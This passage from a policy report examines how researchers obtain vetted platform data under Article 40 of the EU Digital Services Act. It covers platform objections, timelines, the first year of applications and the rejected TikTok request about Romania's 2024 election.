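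No provision lists the data that must stay in a secure environment. The European Commission left that to the coordinator, case by case, according to how sensitive the data are. In the Ghent case, a download would probably suffice for a table of average viewing times, while individual records of teenagers' behaviour would be an obvious candidate for a secure environment. Where the coordinator requires one, the operator must document that it:

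- limits the risk that anyone reads, copies, alters or removes data without permission;
- gives each researcher a unique login and access only to the data in the request;
- keeps logs of who accessed the system;
- provides enough computing power for the project;
- monitors whether these measures work.

The act lets the platform run the environment itself or use a third party, such as the French data centre in EDMO's pilot. A third party seems preferable where the research could embarrass the platform, because whoever runs the environment also keeps the access logs.

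The platform must tell the coordinator within three working days that it has provided access. It must also give the team the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. If that documentation would expose a significant vulnerability, the platform must notify the coordinator and, where possible, propose a substitute.

Article 15 also restricts what platforms can demand from researchers. Unless the reasoned request says so, a platform may not impose rules on archiving, storing, refreshing or deleting data, or limit standard analytical tools, in ways that may hinder the research. It may not add any conditions of its own on the processing of personal data. TikTok requires researchers who use its public-data API to refresh their datasets every 30 days. It would need the coordinator's approval to apply that rule to vetted access, as it would for many of the contract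 terms that held up its data in EDMO's pilot. The coordinator can consider a proposed contract, including a confidentiality agreement, but it does so before issuing the request. Article 15 is less clear about terms on other matters, such as liability for leaked trade secrets, and platforms may try to impose them.

According to Coimisiún na Meán, vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone not covered by the application, including a journal's peer reviewers. After giving a researcher a chance to respond, the coordinator can end their access if an investigation finds that they no longer meet the conditions.

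Despite Tromble and de Vreese's advice, the act has no procedure for researchers to revise their risk assessments or the request itself once they learn what the data look like. Coimisiún na Meán notes that the rules expressly provide for changes to a reasoned request only when the platform asks for them.

### When the platform objects

A platform has 15 days from receiving the reasoned request to ask the coordinator to amend it. The DSA allows this only if the platform does not have access to the data, or if providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, the platform must propose another way to provide access, or other data that would be sufficient for the research. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act expressly allows a platform to refuse outright.

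Suppose the Dublin platform answers that it has deleted the individual records and kept only averages. The coordinator must check whether the platform has substantiated this and whether the loss is permanent. If both are true, the averages may be all the team can get. Encryption can be an equally good reason for not providing data, for example when a messaging service cannot read its users' messages. A platform has a weaker case if it holds the records but has never calculated the breakdown the team wants. Researchers can avoid that argument by requesting the underlying records and doing the calculation themselves.

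The platform might instead object that details of its recommendation system would help spammers manipulate the feed. The coordinator then weighs how likely and severe the harm is, and how much the access modalities already reduce it. A vague objection should fail this test, and even a well-founded one may justify only a secure environment or the removal of a few variables the team does not need.

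Trade secrets are the objection most open to abuse, because a platform can describe almost any internal test as commercially sensitive. Under recital 21 of the delegated act, such concerns may lead to extra confidentiality requirements but not to "automatic" refusal, which leaves a little room for refusal in an extreme case. Recital 97 of the DSA is firmer, stating that commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data necessary for the research. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do, so a court may eventually have to decide how far this protection goes. The more immediate danger for researchers is that a coordinator accepts substitute data too coarse to answer their question.

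The coordinator has 15 days to decide on the amendment request. It must tell the lead researcher about the platform's objection and may ask for information, but the act gives the researcher no right to comment.

A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to request mediation, and it must pay for it. The coordinator can decline to take part, and either side can stop at any time. If they reach no agreement, the coordinator's decision stands. Mediation therefore gives a platform little power to overturn a request, though the platform can use it to delay.

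### How long it can take

The longest ordinary timetable is as follows:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator of establishment | 80 working days |
| Amendment request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decision on the amendment request | Coordinator of establishment | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choosing a mediator and starting | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
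| Mediation | Platform, coordinator and mediator | 40 working days |

The DSA counts its two 15-day periods in calendar days, while the delegated act uses working days. The total is 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. If the Ghent team applied on 11 January 2027, it could expect a decision by about 3 May, and a dispute could last until about 1 September, before allowing for public holidays.

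The 33 weeks run to the end of mediation and don't include delivery of the data, because the reasoned request sets its own date for that. The coordinator can extend its 80 days in justified cases, such as a transfer of personal data outside the EU. It must give reasons and a new date, but the act sets no maximum. Either side may go to court before, during or after mediation. A team that wants to study an election should therefore apply most of a year ahead or rely on public data.

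If the platform still withheld the data, the Ghent team would need the Commission to take up the case, because the Irish coordinator cannot fine the platform for breaching Article 40.

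## Proving eligibility and need: the first year of applications

In spring 2025, half a year before the portal opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed researchers about their plans to apply, and 116 replied. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) suggests strong demand. Of the respondents, 103 intended to apply within a year, and they expected to file 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. The regulator calls these figures indicative. It recruited respondents through research networks, and people with no interest in platform data had little reason to answer.

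When the regulator asked respondents which types of data they would request, 57% chose anonymous records of individuals, such as histories of what people engaged with, 55% chose data on a platform's systems or governance, and 53% chose pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names. Many of the requests for anonymous records would probably fall under the GDPR, because a long engagement history can often identify a person. Applicants who call data anonymous must prove that it is, and it is not enough that they themselves do not know who the users are, according to the Center for User Rights, a project of the German group that helped DRI sue X.

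Respondents mentioned funding most often as a barrier (58%), followed by the application process (47%) and compliance requirements (45%). Some 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms. Of the 27 respondents who had used the companies' own access programmes, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none.

### Applications and outcomes

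The seven services that respondents most wanted to study all have their EU base in Ireland, which would have received 317 of the 448 early applications. Under section 187 of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as amended in 2024, an application forwarded by another country's coordinator counts as an application to the Irish regulator. The regulator can demand more information before it approves or refuses the application.

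Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The survey's respondents alone had expected to file about nine times as many in six months. Most of the 49 concerned social media, and common topics were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission described the applications as under assessment, although the Irish regulator had already refused at least one in February.

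No application for vetted access had succeeded by mid-September, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller was speaking at a conference in Hamburg, and Bruns (2026) reported the remarks on 16 September in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. These are one listener's notes, but Weller was well placed to know because GESIS advises applicants. By then even the newest of the 49 applications had passed the ordinary limit of 80 working days, so the coordinators must have refused each one or extended its deadline, unless the applicant withdrew. Weller also said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval, which suggests that extensions are common.

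The first approval may well end up in court. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing from the first half of 2026, the law firm Matheson expects Irish case law to develop quickly. The firm notes that if a platform thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all, it may have to challenge the reasoned request through the appeal routes in the Broadcasting Act, which have tight deadlines. Some coordinators are still introducing researchers to the system. Slovenia's coordinator, AKOS, scheduled an information event for 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*).

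### The rejected TikTok application

The best-documented refusal concerns a request for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election, the first round of which the country's constitutional court annulled. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes the request, which their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar made from two Dutch universities. The team suspected that paid influencers and live streams had unfairly amplified some candidates, and wanted to measure the effect and see how TikTok applied its own rules.

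They requested some public data that was hard to get through TikTok's research API, such as posts under particular hashtags and from particular accounts. They also requested internal material: data on how people reshared posts outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and the company's guidelines for enforcing its community standards.

The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, which they give as the day the portal went live, a day before the delegated act entered into force. The Irish regulator's refusal reached them on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. They had failed five of the seven conditions:

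| Condition | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a research organisation | Failed | Documents not in English or Irish |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed | Too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | Met | |
| Data security and confidentiality | Failed | Too little proof |
| Necessity and proportionality | Failed | Data and time frames not justified enough |
| Contribution to knowledge of systemic risks | Met | |
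| Free publication of results | Failed | Unclear what they would publish, given data protection |

Scholars have worried that coordinators would read "systemic risk" narrowly, but this team seems to have met that requirement. Its application fell short mostly for lack of proof. For example, all three researchers worked full-time at universities but did not adequately document it. Irish law allowed the regulator to ask for the missing documents before deciding, but the team's account mentions no such request.

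Goanta and Iamnitchi mainly blame their own assumptions. They had prepared security and data management plans to the standard that had won them research grants. A grant application, they write, is largely a conversation among academics, whereas in a vetted-access application researchers ask a public authority for a decision that someone may challenge in court. The authority therefore needs evidence on file for every condition. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that the Dutch coordinator's assessment was a non-binding opinion and that Irish law governed the whole procedure.

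Researchers are advised to treat the application as the university's, with a researcher leading it, and to involve lawyers, security staff and the data protection officer from the start. Teams from several universities also need contracts that settle issues such as who is liable for a data breach.

It is hard to generalise from one refusal. Two members of the team had taken part in the European Research Council's pilot, so less experienced applicants might do worse. But the team also applied on the first day, partly to test the system, and had little official guidance to follow. The Irish regulator published its detailed guidance for applicants on 20 February (MLex, *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access*, 2026), the day after the team heard that its application had failed.

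### "Necessary and proportionate"

Applicants have to justify requesting data they have never seen. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, calls the result a "data standoff". The researcher guesses what the platform holds, the platform may answer that it has no such data, and neither the researcher nor the coordinator can easily check. Van de Kerkhof compares the data catalogue to a restaurant menu, because researchers may request data that it does not list but have no way of knowing what that data is.

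Weller called the platforms' data catalogues "highly superficial" in September 2026, and GESIS was about to launch a website to monitor them. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) compared the catalogues published since November 2025. Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and APIs, which are little help to researchers seeking non-public data. TikTok, Amazon and Temu published tables mainly of numerical measures. Zalando, the fashion retailer, offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on content moderation. It is hard to see why the social networks could not list such material too.

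Van de Kerkhof points out that applicants who request already public data may in effect have to audit the platform's research API to show that it is inadequate. The TikTok team faced this problem with its hashtag posts.

*Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) argues that coordinators should read the condition broadly and allow access to "system-level data", which describe how a whole platform behaves over a period. Its main example is political polarisation. Whether a user is polarised depends on where everyone else stands, so a sample of posts selected by keyword cannot measure it. Most existing research also places people on the American liberal-conservative scale, but in France attitudes to elites, institutions and the EU matter separately. Researchers may not know which divisions matter in a country until they have seen the data. The paper therefore proposes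 letting researchers request all the posts and users in a given network during a set period. It concedes that a narrower request may be enough when the risk is already well defined.

Such a request would cover many people unconnected to the harm in question. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", or speculative requests without a clear research objective. Legislators also chose the limit deliberately. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) traces it to the same Council draft that created the right to public data, and describes it as a way to balance researchers' rights against other interests.

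Botero Arcila and colleagues make a good case that some questions need broad data, but a request must be proportionate as well as necessary. A dataset can be indispensable to a study and still intrude too much on users. Limiting the period covered, coding identities and using a secure processing environment would help make a request proportionate, and an applicant who asks for everything on a network will probably need all three.

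### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", although both rely on the GDPR's definition of personal data. Annabell argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to predefined, aggregated and numerical datasets. She bases this on the catalogues and on ten submissions on the draft delegated act, which covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data, for instance by building tools to record things they do not currently log.

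At the other extreme, McNally's *Submission to Call for Evidence* (2023), written for a research centre at University College Dublin, asked for access to technical documentation and even to "institutional memory", meaning what a company's staff know. A sociologist who wants to know why certain posts stay up may learn more from the moderators' instructions than from a table of removals. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) likewise criticises the process for demanding so much specificity from people who can see little of a platform's systems.

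The law supports a fairly broad reading. The delegated act's examples include much more than numerical tables, and Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may request "any type of data" if they meet the conditions. That weakens Amazon's and Booking.com's position considerably. Meta's position has more support, since a platform may object that it does not have the data. The same objection would probably defeat a request for knowledge that exists only in employees' heads. It is less certain whether researchers can request internal policy documents. Van de Kerkhof considered it unclear in 2025 whether the act covers them or information that a platform infers about its users. The TikTok team's request for enforcement guidelines could have tested the point, but it was refused before TikTok had to respond.

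### Who qualifies and who can afford to apply

Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, which excludes freelance researchers, most journalists and corporate research departments. Non-profit groups can qualify, but Global Partners Digital warns of restrictive interpretations of who counts as a researcher. NGO staff made up 12% of respondents to the Irish survey, so a strict interpretation would affect a sizeable minority of likely applicants.

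The cost of meeting the application requirements further limits who can apply. In the survey, 79% of respondents had access to a data protection officer and 74% to legal services, but only 39% had a secure processing environment and 16% had full funding for their planned applications. Weller added that applicants must meet ISO 27001 and 27002, international standards for information security, which would be expensive for a small institute. Pierri and colleagues contrast the platforms' well-resourced legal teams with the small and fragmented ones at universities.

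CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* lists the required risk analysis and safeguards among the system's structural limitations for researchers outside Europe. Van de Kerkhof, by contrast, worries that the rules are too open to universities under political pressure. A government could press such a university to hand over Europeans' personal data, and the act gives coordinators little guidance on when to refuse access for that reason.

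### Whether the burden of proof defeats the purpose

Put together, the critics' complaints amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The EU created vetted access because outsiders know too little about what happens inside platforms.
2. To get access, researchers must show that particular data are necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk.
3. They can show this only if they already know roughly what data exist and what the data could reveal.
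4. Platforms have that knowledge and publish little of it.

It follows that vetted access works best for harms that researchers already understand, and worst for those that nobody outside the company has noticed.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. Applicants do not have to name every variable. They could start by requesting documentation or aggregate figures, then use what they learn to request individual records. But the second request would need a new application, and two decisions at 80 working days each would take about 32 weeks. The argument therefore shows that exploratory research is slow and laborious under these rules, not that it is impossible.

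Goanta and Iamnitchi partly accept the case for a heavy burden. They describe vetted access as "a legal procedure with an incredibly high burden of proof" and think this fits research into Europe's most serious vulnerabilities. They say that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. The platforms go further and say that researchers could not be trusted to handle the data carefully. Weller answered that the same companies regularly sell data to customers.

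The sensitivity of platform data justifies demanding proof of data security and may sometimes justify limits on publication, but it is a poor reason to turn away a university employee over the language of a document. Coordinators could reasonably ask for less proof when a request involves no personal data or trade secrets, since sensitivity is hardly a concern there.

In *Moving targets, moving politics*, De Vreese and Tromble (2026) interpret the early difficulties more hopefully, as a sign that binding rules have begun to threaten the platforms' power. They recommend enforcing the system rather than redesigning it. The threat to their power may explain the platforms' delays over public data and their thin catalogues, but not the lack of approvals, because applications have so far stalled with the regulators, before any platform had to hand over data.

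De Vreese and Tromble also describe the regulators as under-resourced, which is a more likely cause. The Irish regulator has a dedicated team that includes academics, but it was still advertising for a manager for vetted access, through the recruiter Cpl, until 1 April 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that poorly prepared applications waste scarce places in the Irish queue. Yet the queue was short, with only 49 applications across the whole EU when the Irish regulator had reason to expect hundreds. Staff shortages may have slowed the work, but the difficulty of each case, and of setting precedents that could end up in court, probably mattered more.
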